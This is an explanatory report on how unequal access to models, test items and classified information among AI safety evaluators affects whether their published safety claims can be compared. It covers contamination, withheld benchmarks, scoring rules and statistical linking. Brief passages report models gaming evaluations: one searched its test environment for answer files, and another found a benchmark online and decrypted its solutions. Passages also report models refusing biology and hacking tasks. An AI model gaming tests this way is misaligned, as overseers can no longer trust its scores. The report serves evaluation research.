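# Unequal data access among AI evaluators and the comparability of published safety claims

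## What a safety evaluation is made of

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or would do it if someone asked. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and behaviour that escapes human control. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a model report, which many call a system card. Government institutes, academics and independent organisations test many of the same models. The evaluator is whoever runs the test, including the developer.

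Evaluators don't all have access to the same models and test questions. A university group may have a good set of questions but only the public version of a model. The developer has every version of the model but may not have the questions a government wrote using classified intelligence. So when two evaluators publish different results, a reader can't immediately tell whether they disagree about the model or examined different things.

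Four organisations outside the developers come up repeatedly. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a government body that has been building its testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart is a small centre at NIST, the US standards agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and, as NIST records, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It got a third name in autumn 2026, along with President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, described the order's effects at another agency. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the new name and lists unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national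 security among the centre's tasks. Most of its published evaluations appeared under the name CAISI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and has stopped publishing its research, though it still issues draft guidance for comment.

METR is an independent nonprofit that measures, among other things, the length of tasks AI systems can finish on their own. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) covered the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which mostly doesn't test models itself. *The Launch of AVERI*, by its cofounder Brundage, describes a think tank that wants outside auditors to check developers' safety claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information".

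### One test, taken apart

In November 2026 the company Reflection released Beam, a model whose weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers several tests of biological knowledge, and its account of the virology test clearly shows all the usual parts of a safety evaluation.

A safety evaluation starts with test items, each of which is a question together with its scoring rule. The items here come from the Virology Capabilities Test, made by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it covers knowledge that could help a legitimate researcher as well as somebody building a weapon. The July 2026 release has 279 questions. Reflection ran a subset of 107 text-only questions and dropped the 172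 that need images.

Each question offers between four and ten statements, and an answer key marks which are correct. A response is scored as correct only if it selects all the correct statements and no others, so a model that finds four of five gets no credit. Accuracy is the share of responses that match the key exactly, with every question weighted equally. Random guessing rarely succeeds, because four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024.

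A safety evaluation also tests a particular version of the model. The name "Beam" can refer to several versions, because a developer saves many states of a model during training and may also keep a pre-mitigation version, from before it added safeguards or with the safeguards removed. Developers often call this version "helpful-only". The version can differ even within a single model report. For example, Reflection used a state of Beam from before launch for a separate trial with human participants.

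Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to draw out a model's best performance, including the choice of prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing effort. Reflection set each model to its highest reasoning effort, allowed up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call, and ran the whole subset three times. It gave the models no tools or worked examples. This is fairly light elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists heavier methods, such as extra training on the subject, software that lets the model look things up and retry, and deliberately breaking the safeguards. Even with these, the institute wrote, it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much from a model as a determined user could. Elicitation can also make a result too high if an evaluator tunes its prompts on the same questions it later scores,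 so the institute keeps the two sets of questions separate.

Grading a multiple-choice test is mostly simple, but formatting can cause errors. The software's answer template contained a dollar sign, which some models copied into their answers, and the program then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the dollar sign for every model. It also counted refusals on this test as wrong answers. For a different biology test, with free-form answers, it had three AI models vote on each response using an expert's marking guide.

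A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score. Beam's 52% on the text-only questions might look mediocre to a reader who didn't know that experts scored 21.1%. But experts and models may not be tested under the same conditions. SecureBio's reference figure for a companion test on human pathogens comes from experts who each answered questions from their own field, while the models had to answer all 100.

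A transcript is the full record of what the model received, wrote and did, and it can show things that a score can't. Reflection reviewed the transcripts from a task about designing DNA fragments and noticed that Beam had searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. Beam found nothing useful, so the score stands. If it had, no one could have told from the score alone that the result wasn't honest.

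The last part is the conclusion. Reflection states that the virology result covers only the text questions and does not directly measure whether Beam would help someone do harm, whether the work would succeed in a laboratory, or how much a user would improve. It then weighs the result with others and rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited".

### Who holds the parts

| Part | Who usually holds it | What other evaluators usually see |
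|---|---|---|
| Items and answer key | The test's author, often a specialist organisation; governments for the most sensitive ones | Public items, or a copy under a licence or agreement |
| Weights and pre-mitigation versions | The developer | The public interface, sometimes more |
| Elicitation and grading details | Whoever ran the test | Whatever the write-up includes |
| Human baseline data | The test's author | A summary figure |
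| Transcripts | Whoever ran the test | Excerpts, if anything |
| Training and incident records | The developer | Selected passages in a model report |
| Information about attackers and their methods | Governments | Very little |

Beam is unusual because its weights are public. For most leading models, only the developer has the weights, and an academic group often has just the interface available to any paying customer.

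Test items can be as hard to obtain as the model. Reflection's hacking tests came from a security firm, Irregular, which does not publish its challenges. Secrecy guards against contamination, in which test items enter a model's training data and raise its score. In biology, it also keeps dangerous knowledge out of circulation. A marking guide can also reveal dangerous information. For Reflection's trial with human participants, another firm, Nemesys Insights, helped write a guide for grading plans to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, and the guide deliberately omits several key points for this reason.

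Governments have a further advantage in their access to highly sensitive information about threat actors, which no contract with a developer can supply. A test is informative about risk only if its questions match a plausible route to harm, and the AI Security Institute notes that working out those routes often requires such information.

### Scores, threshold claims and judgements of risk

Evaluators publish three quite different kinds of statement, and people tend to compare them as if they were one.

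A score is a number from a particular test, such as Beam's 52%. Two scores are comparable when a reader can attribute the gap between them to the models or to chance, rather than to differences in testing. NIST's statistical guidance, as the trade news site Executive Gov summarises it, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Beam's 52% is its accuracy on the 107 virology questions that Reflection ran, though it could vary somewhat between runs. As an estimate of accuracy on all possible virology questions of that type, it has a standard error of about five percentage points, even assuming, generously, that the 107 are a random sample.

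A threshold claim is a statement that a model does or does not reach a capability level defined by a safety policy. Reaching the level is supposed to trigger a response, usually stronger safeguards. Some threshold claims are neither a yes nor a no. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the developer could not rule out that the model gave the degree of help with weapons that its policy calls ASL-3, and that it released the model under the matching safeguards. Being unable to rule out a capability is a much weaker claim than having found it. Two threshold claims are comparable when they share both the definition of the level and the burden of proof. An evaluator that must rule out a capability and one that must demonstrate it can publish opposite claims from identical scores. It would help if evaluators fixed in advance which results count as reaching the level, as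 the AI Security Institute has said it wants to do.

A judgement of overall risk also takes in who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and what else is available to an attacker. Two such judgements are comparable when they cover the same kind of release and use the same baseline. Beam beat the virology experts by 31 percentage points, yet Reflection rated its biological risk as Limited, which in Reflection's policy means that the model brings no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. Several of those models scored about as well. Reflection also considered a refusal test, a trial with 20 novices, and the practical obstacles that no model removes. But the rating would change if the comparable models did, and someone who compared Beam with a world without such models could accept every score in the document and still reject the rating.

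### Reproduction and replication

Reproducing a result means running the same test on the same model again, while replicating it means testing the same claim with new items or another team. A reproduction of Beam's virology score would use the public weights, the same 107 questions from SecureBio and the settings Reflection describes, and it should give a score close to 52%. A replication might test whether Beam still beats the experts on new virology questions written by other people. That score need not be close to 52%, because the new questions may be harder or easier.

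Reproduction and replication catch different faults. A failed reproduction points to a mistake or to a detail that the first evaluator left out. A successful one doesn't show that the questions were good, because an error in the answer key will affect every run in the same way. Replication can expose such an error, but a failed replication is harder to interpret, because the original claim may be wrong or the new test may measure something slightly different.

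Reproducing an evaluation requires access to its items and the exact model version, while evaluators who can write their own questions can attempt a replication with access to only the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* observed in 2026 that consistent practices for this are only beginning to emerge.

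### Why two published results disagree

If two evaluators report different results for what seems to be the same model and subject, the difference may be due to chance, or they may have used different test items, model versions, or procedures.

Evaluators often use different test items because their access differs. An evaluator without an agreement with Irregular can't run Irregular's challenges, so it will use something else or write its own. Items can also differ for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Reflection left out 172 virology questions because they contain images, so a second evaluator that ran all 279 would get a different score. Using an older release of the same test would also change the score.

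When evaluators test different versions of a model, the reason is usually access, since only the developer can share unreleased versions. Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A biology test of Fable 5 may mostly measure the safeguards. The version also mattered when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short of running one by itself, while the fully trained version refused. An outsider with only the public version would have seen the refusal without learning what the model could do. On a test that counts refusals as wrong answers, like the virology test, the outsider might mistake the refusal for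 ignorance.

Unlike the other components of an evaluation, procedure can differ even between evaluators with identical access. The DNA fragment task shows how much the counting rule alone can change a result. Reflection gave Beam ten DNA sequences and three attempts at each. Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed, or 82.1%. Reflection excluded the other two attempts because they ran out of time; counting them as failures would have lowered the figure to 76.7%. If a sequence counts as solved when any of its attempts passes, the figure is 100%. All three figures describe the same model on the same items in the same run, and each is defensible. Readers can reconcile them only if the counting rule is clearly stated, and more access would not change that.

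Evaluators should not always use the same procedure for every model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to grade every model's answers in the same way, but it allows more variation in how they obtain the answers. An evaluator who wants to find out the most a model can do has good reason to adapt the prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what another can do. But two scores then differ partly because someone worked harder on one of the models.

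Access also affects how thoroughly an evaluator can test a model. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and that some now get days instead of weeks. These evaluators may know they should allow more attempts and a larger token budget but be unable to.

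## Why test questions are withheld

An evaluator needs the questions to rerun someone else's test, but they may be withheld for four reasons. Someone could learn from them how to do harm. They could leak into training data, which would spoil the test. Their owner may sell access or limit it by contract. A government may have classified them. Several of these reasons can apply to one test, but each excludes different people and has a different remedy.

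### Hazard

A good test of dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge. The answer key includes solutions that someone seeking to misuse it would otherwise have to work out alone, and even a question without its answer can reveal which step of a protocol tends to go wrong.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. To try to avoid publishing dangerous material, the team wrote questions about knowledge close to it, such as a precursor or a component. The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive, and two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question. With outside lawyers, the team also checked the set against US export-control rules, which can stop people from sharing technical information with foreigners even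 if it isn't classified.

The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private set. To check whether the public questions are a fair stand-in for these hazardous ones, it tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on both sets before and after "unlearning", which is extra training meant to erase hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Both times, the model did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones.

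This result is encouraging for anyone who has only the public questions, but the evidence is limited to one small model in two states. With 122 questions, the standard error at the higher score is more than four percentage points. A much stronger model might answer every public question correctly and still fail on the private set, and someone without the private questions couldn't detect this.

When test questions are withheld because they are hazardous, access depends on whom their owner trusts and who decides what counts as hazardous. In its principles for model assessment, SecureBio commits to withholding hazardous material, which it identifies with a refusal list called BioTIER or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. It also promises to tell readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions, which is helpful, although readers still have to trust SecureBio's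 judgment.

### Exam secrecy

Most questions on the biology test LAB-Bench would be of little use to an attacker, because they ask a model to read figures, search databases or plan the steps of a cloning experiment. Rodriques (2024) announced that the research organisation FutureHouse was releasing 80% of the test and keeping 20% private to watch for contamination.

The check runs a model on both parts. If the parts are equally hard, a model that hasn't seen the questions should get about the same score on each, while a model that has memorised the public part will do better there. The smallest leak the check can detect depends on the number of private questions. If there are about 500 and the model gets 60% right, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. A gap of less than about five points could therefore easily be chance, so the check will catch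 heavy contamination but may miss a mild case.

Only FutureHouse can run this check. Everyone else has only the public part of the benchmark. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, which documents a ready-to-run version, describes this part as slightly smaller than the set FutureHouse originally used, so outsiders who try to reproduce the original scores are running a different subset. This affects many published safety claims, because parts of LAB-Bench are among the three most common publicly described tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is another of the three.

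AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons, tests whether chatbots resist harmful requests in 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts, both drawn at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other confidential and uses it to grade systems. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the grading set while it looks for signs that developers have tuned their systems to the old ones.

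MLCommons also withholds the grader, a group of AI models that judge the answers. A developer with a copy could use it to block every chatbot answer that the grader would fail. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even if it were not completely safe.

Answers can leak during a test as well as through training. Some authors encrypt their published answer keys to keep readable answers out of training data, but that may no longer be enough. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the introduction to a podcast episode, relays a report by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a question, found the test's dataset online and worked out how to decrypt the solutions.

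Wider access to the questions can't fix this kind of inequality, because a test stops working once everyone has seen it. The owner can instead run the secret questions on other people's models and publish the scores.

### Licences and contracts

MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four forms of AILuminate. The demo has 1,200 prompts under an open licence, CC BY 4.0. Two practice tests use 12,000 prompts under MLCommons' own licence. One runs on the user's machine with a public grader, and the other runs online with the private grader. Only the official test leads to publishable results.

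The MLCommons page describes the demo as a 10% sample of the official test, while Ghosh and colleagues describe it as 10% of the practice set. If the MLCommons description is correct, a tenth of that secret test is public.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing results from the demo, the practice tests or any other part of the suite, apart from the official results. If a university group ran the demo prompts on a chatbot with an official grade of "Very Good" and got alarming answers, the guidelines would forbid it to publish them. It's not obvious how this fits with an open licence on the prompts. The guidelines also allow comparisons only between official results from the same benchmark, version and language. That rule is sensible up to a point, but it also rules out comparing an AILuminate grade with a result from anyone else's test.

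Contracts also bind the people who write questions. MLCommons owns the prompts its suppliers produce and forbids suppliers to license the same data to several parties. SecureBio asks people writing questions for a laboratory biology test to sign an agreement covering privacy and pay. In its information sheet for them, which doesn't name the test, SecureBio says that the test won't be open access and that it may publish part of the test, publish nothing, or grant conditional access. It also commits to giving the results to any organisation with a record of handling such datasets responsibly, but even a careful new research group has no such record yet.

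Access to the Virology Capabilities Test is mainly through agreements with SecureBio. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the organisation licenses evaluations to several leading developers. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would supply the virology test to the European Commission's AI Office as part of a three-year contract. SecureBio's general terms forbid developers to train on any part of its evaluations. When it runs a private evaluation for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall statistics, so that the developer can't single out tasks to improve on. It also keeps holdout questions that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest.

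Even evaluators with permission may have different releases of a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supported the virology test, describes it as having 322 questions in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, but the July 2026 release that Reflection drew on for Beam has 279. WMDP also shrank, from 4,157 questions in the announcement on the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* page to 3,668 in the paper. In both cases, a reader could not tell from the test's name alone which questions a model had answered.

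A licensing requirement is the easiest of these barriers to remove, since the owner can license the questions to a competent evaluator without making them public. Funding a test can also bring access to its questions, as it did for OpenAI with many of the problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath.

### Classification

A government decides who can see classified questions, whereas the test's owner usually decides when questions are withheld for the other three reasons. Even the person who wrote a classified question can't show it to a colleague who lacks clearance. Clearance alone is generally not enough, because the reader must also need the information for their work.

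Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that tests in areas such as cybersecurity may contain information that would harm national security if leaked. A question might reveal which weakness a government worries about, or what it knows about an attacker's methods. The score can also be sensitive, since an adversary may learn from it which model is good at a particular kind of attack.

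A secret score makes comparison especially difficult. If a developer reports that a model poses little risk and a classified test gave a worse result, the public may never learn that the two conflict. An unclassified summary could reveal the conflict, but outsiders still couldn't check whether it came from harder questions or from a mistake. The published terms of the four tests discussed here include nothing about classification, though the US government has its own classified benchmarks.

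### Who can get the questions

| Questions | Who may obtain them | On what terms | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Developers and government bodies that have an agreement with SecureBio | No training on the questions; SecureBio keeps a holdout set | A description of the test and models' scores |
| WMDP: 122 sensitive biology questions | The research team | Not released | The 3,668 public questions and one model's results on the private set |
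| LAB-Bench: private 20% | FutureHouse | Not released; used to check for contamination | The other 80% |
| AILuminate: demo | Anyone | Open licence on the prompts, but no publication of results | All 1,200 prompts |
| AILuminate: practice set | Developers and others who ask | MLCommons' licence; results for internal use | The demo, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as a tenth of this set |
| AILuminate: official set | MLCommons, which runs the test | Confidential | Grades, overall and by hazard |
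| AILuminate: reserve prompts | MLCommons | Held for rotation into the official set | That they exist |
| Classified tests | Cleared staff who need them | Set by the government | Sometimes a summary, sometimes nothing |

The public can see many test scores. SecureBio's dashboard, for example, covers more than three years of results on its tests for models from nine companies. But readers can't look at the questions a model got wrong and judge whether they mattered.

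### The developer sees the questions anyway

The table leaves out an important recipient of test questions, the developer of the model being tested. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally sends each question over the internet to the developer's interface. The developer's computers have to read the question to run the model on it, so encrypting the connection protects the question only in transit. The developer can then record both the question and the model's answer.

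For the official AILuminate test, MLCommons requires a system to be available through an interface or a hosting service, then sends it the prompts one at a time from its own cloud service. When a closed model is tested on its developer's servers, the developer therefore receives all 12,000 confidential prompts. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways a test can fail. One of their remedies is to check with the developer's engineers that they won't record the prompts.

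The answer key isn't sent with the questions, which gives some protection, but a developer could pay experts to write a new one. Even a developer acting in good faith could train on the questions by accident, because developers have good reasons to keep logs, including checking for misuse, and a logged question could later end up in training data. SecureBio's policy of reporting only overall statistics also gives less protection when a developer keeps logs, because the developer could look up the individual questions itself.

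Repeated testing on the same secret questions can make comparisons between developers unfair. If one company has had ten models tested on them and another has had none, the first has had far more chances to absorb them. Bucknall and colleagues describe a case in which the risk of exposure limited the test itself. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private questions away from OpenAI's interface. This protected the private questions but prevented their use on one of the models people most wanted to test.

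When a model's weights are public, as Beam's are, an evaluator can keep its test questions from the developer by running the model on its own machines. For closed models, the evaluator has to rely on a contract, use each question only a few times, or use a secure enclave, where the hardware is supposed to hide the questions from the developer.

### Should test questions be public?

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues, most of them Stanford researchers, argue for a compromise in which a test's content is private and its design is public. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the scoring formula. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does.

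The group compares five tests by whether their questions are public and how fully they are documented. HELM, Stanford's own collection of tests for language models, is open in both respects, so anyone can audit it or train on it. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep their questions secret and describe only broadly what they cover. The SAT, the American college admissions exam, is close to what the group wants because its questions are secret but its owner publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's face recognition test also hides its data but publishes its protocols and results. Chatbot Arena uses fresh prompts from users, who vote between two anonymous answers.

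Some tests use mixed strategies. Kaggle, which runs data science competitions, gives contestants feedback on one part of the data and decides the final ranking on a hidden part. Other tests generate new questions from templates for each run.

Part of the argument for keeping test questions private comes from economics. A developer that knows exactly how it will be tested can work on passing the test rather than improving the model. Truong and colleagues review one mathematical model in which the best result requires some randomness in the scoring, where the result is measured as accuracy minus the effort spent adapting to the test. In another, an examiner who hides how much each measure counts can push candidates to spread their effort more widely, provided they dislike risk and know more about their own strengths than the examiner does. But the group also cites a model in which secrecy makes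 the assessment less accurate because the examiner misjudges what candidates believe about it. These models were developed for other settings and apply to AI testing only by analogy, and the paper has no experiment on whether hiding AI test questions changes what developers do.

In this compromise, Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content, which they want to keep private, yet elsewhere they ask for scoring methods to be public. For comparing results, the rule should clearly be public, because it alone can change a score a great deal, as it did on Beam's DNA task. A test owner can publish the rule and still hide the software that applies it, much as MLCommons publishes its standard for judging answers and keeps its grader secret.

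The best argument for withholding test questions is that an owner can release a private question later but can't take back one that people have already copied. A mistaken release can harm the public if the question is hazardous, and even if it isn't, the field loses a measurement that took experts time and money to build. Withheld questions can still allow comparison, because a single trusted body can run the same ones on every model. This might give more comparable scores than a public test that each developer runs in its own way.

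The best argument for publishing test questions is that outsiders can then find and correct mistakes. A wrong answer key, or a set of questions that misses the main danger, can go uncorrected for years if only a few people have access and most of them work for the test's owner. Li and colleagues made WMDP partly because they thought private tests were holding back research. Those tests covered only a few routes to harm, so a low score didn't show that a model was safe. Researchers working on unlearning also had no public benchmark to use. Secrecy can also hide conflicts of interest. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI sells training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks, and that the data may resemble the tests. Their paper also describes the view of advocates of full openness, who would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions.

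The case for withholding test questions is stronger when they cover hazardous biology. A public set of related questions, like WMDP's, can meet some of the need for open research. For questions that aren't hazardous, publishing most of them and keeping a reserve set, as FutureHouse does, seems better than withholding them all. Outsiders can then find mistakes in the published questions, and the reserve set can help detect contamination.

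A ban on publishing results is harder to defend than a ban on publishing questions. Publishing a score on AILuminate's practice prompts doesn't reveal the questions or help anyone build a weapon. MLCommons may reasonably worry that developers would advertise scores on prompts they had trained for. But it already requires companies to label such results as unofficial when they share them internally, and it could ask for the same label on published results.

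## When scores from different tests can be compared

When a test's owner withholds its questions, other evaluators use different ones. Readers can sometimes still compare the scores, depending on how the two sets of questions differ, how large they are and whether anything connects them.

### Two models, two sets of questions

Suppose a test has 200 public items and 100 restricted ones, and two models get these scores. For now, take the percentages as exact.

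| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 public items | 80% (160 correct) | 75% (150 correct) |
| 100 restricted items | 40% (40 correct) | 50% (50 correct) |
| All 300 items | 66.7% (200 correct) | 66.7% (200 correct) |

Models A and B get the same score on the whole test. But suppose a university group has only the public items and tests A, while a government institute tests B on the restricted ones. The university publishes 80% for A and the institute publishes 50% for B, so A seems to be 30 points ahead. If they swap models, the university publishes 75% for B and the institute publishes 40% for A, so B seems to be 35 points ahead. The gaps arise because the restricted items are harder, not because either group made a mistake.

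Subtracting a fixed number of points from every public score would not correct for the extra difficulty here, because A drops 40 points between the two sets and B drops only 25. The tie also depends on the mix of items. B would lead by 62.5% to 60% if there were equal numbers of public and restricted items, and A would lead by 72% to 70% if there were four public items for every restricted one.

If both evaluators had access to all 300 items, the misleading gap would disappear. They would still have to decide how much weight to give the restricted items, which depends on what the test is for.

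### Items missing from a run

Sometimes evaluators run the same test but leave out part of it. In that case a reader can calculate how much the missing items could matter. Take a model that scores 70% on 477 of a test's 500 items. If it would have failed all 23 of the others, its full score is 66.8%. If it would have passed them all, its full score is 71.4%. In general, for a model that gets a share s right on m of n items:

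lowest possible full score = s × m/n

highest possible full score = s × m/n + (n − m)/n

The bounds hold whatever the reason items are missing, which is useful because items rarely go missing at random. An evaluator may drop items that crash its software or need a tool it doesn't have, and those could easily be harder than average.

The range of possible full scores widens as more items are left out. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A model that scored 80% on those 34 could have a full score anywhere from 68% to 83%. Beam scored 52% on 107 of the 279 virology questions, so its full score could be anywhere from 20% to 82%.

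Missing items can also reverse a close ranking. If one model beats another by two points on the same 477 items of a 500-item test, the second model could still be up to 2.7 points ahead on the full test.

Refusals create the same problem when an evaluator wants to know what a model can do. In September 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.1, which often refused tasks close to biology or hacking, and passed the refused requests to two other Claude models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on one test, SRE Bench. The score was 22.9% with their help and 10.7% when the assisted tasks were counted as failures. Those percentages imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%.

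All three figures are correct, and which one to use is a question of method. But none of them measures how Fable 5.1 would do on SRE Bench if it didn't refuse. That score could be anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%, and no scoring rule can narrow the range. To narrow it, an evaluator would need access to a version of the model without the safeguards.

Counting refusals as failures can lower a model's rank substantially. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when another model answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.6% and fell from second place to 94th.

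### How much is chance

As an estimate for all questions of its type, Beam's 52% had a standard error of about five points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for such an error, where p is the score and n the number of independent questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

95% margin = 1.96 × standard error

For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points on a test with 33 items and 4.5 points on one with 477. A model that answers about half of 33 questions correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Developers have published results from tests of both sizes.

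The uncertainty is larger for the gap between two models. If each model has its own random sample of 33 questions, the margin of error on the gap is about 24 points; with 477 questions each, it is 6.3. Miller points out that an analyst can test such a gap even if the two reports used different subsets, as long as both subsets are random. Unequal access usually breaks that condition, for example, when somebody has sorted the questions into public and restricted sets by how dangerous they are.

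A comparison between two models is more precise when both answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question cancels out that shared difficulty. With 477 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the margin of error on the gap between their scores falls from 6.3 points to 4.5. But this calculation needs both models' results on every question, so others can't do it if a developer publishes only an average, even if everyone has the questions.

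Repeated runs remove only part of the uncertainty in a score, because the rest comes from having a limited number of questions. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions, from 0 to 100%. In that case, even unlimited repeats would cut the margin of error for 33 questions from 17 points to about 10.

The formula can also fail badly on small tests when the score is near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 33 questions of a weapons test, the calculated margin of error is zero, which would mean that the model could never answer such a question. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range from 0% to 10%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* after simulating thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the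 time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

All these margins assume that the questions are independent. Questions from the same source are often similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined this effect in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks drawn from two projects were about as informative as 26 drawn at random. The effect was much larger for school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems varied more than three times as much when the problems came from 10 templates instead of 100. A hacking test with dozens of tasks inside two or three simulated networks could have the same weakness.

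NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* also notes that when models are ranked, two can differ clearly in accuracy on a fixed set of questions without differing clearly on the wider population of questions. In that case, a developer could truthfully report that its model beat a rival on the test, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that it is better at the subject.

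### Putting two tests on one scale

School examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers, and they use a family of methods called item response theory. The simplest version is the Rasch model. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

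When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. Both are measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. One extra logit therefore raises the probability to 73%, and two raise it to 88%.

Suppose for simplicity that the items within each test are equally difficult. One evaluator runs model A on test X, another runs model B on test Y, and both models score 73%. A's ability is then one logit above the difficulty of X, and B's is one logit above the difficulty of Y.

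We can't tell from this which model is better. If we add 5 to both B's ability and Y's difficulty, the difference between them is still one logit, and the formula predicts the same score. B could be three logits more able than A or three logits less, and the results would fit equally well. Testing more models on each side doesn't help as long as the two sides share no model and no item.

Suppose both evaluators also run a third model, R, as an anchor. It scores 50% on X, so its ability equals X's difficulty. It scores 73% on Y, so its ability is one logit above Y's difficulty. Y must therefore be one logit easier than X. This puts both tests on the same scale, where A is one logit more able than B despite their identical scores. A's predicted score on Y is 88%, and B's predicted score on X is 50%.

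The two evaluators only had to run the same anchor model under the same conditions and publish the results, without showing each other their questions. This makes an anchor model a good way to compare restricted tests. The alternative is to share some items, as exam boards often do, but the owner of a restricted test would then have to release part of it.

AI models also make better anchors than people do, because a model can take every test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which uses models to link separate parts of a large question bank, notes that having every human test-taker answer every item is rarely feasible. A model with public weights, like Beam, is especially convenient because every evaluator can run the identical version in private. Evaluators may decide against testing a closed model at all if doing so would expose their questions to its developer. According to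 *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the organisers of ARC-AGI declined to run their verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days. The model therefore had no score on the private questions that could have linked them to other tests.

A link is only as precise as the scores used to estimate it. If X and Y have 33 items each, the 95% margin on A's one-logit lead is about 1.5 logits, so B could still be the more able model. With 477 items in each test, the margin is about 0.4 logits. More anchor models would narrow the margin, but with 33 items per test, even a perfect link would leave a margin of 1.1 logits because A's and B's own scores are uncertain.

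### What has to be true for a link to work

The arithmetic above assigns each model a single ability. The 300-item example shows how this can fail, since A was better on the public items and B on the restricted ones, which no single ranking can produce. The restricted items would seem 1.8 logits harder than the public ones with A as the anchor, but only 1.1 logits harder with B. Only an analyst with both anchors would have any warning of the problem, although the difference between the two links in this example is just within the range of chance.

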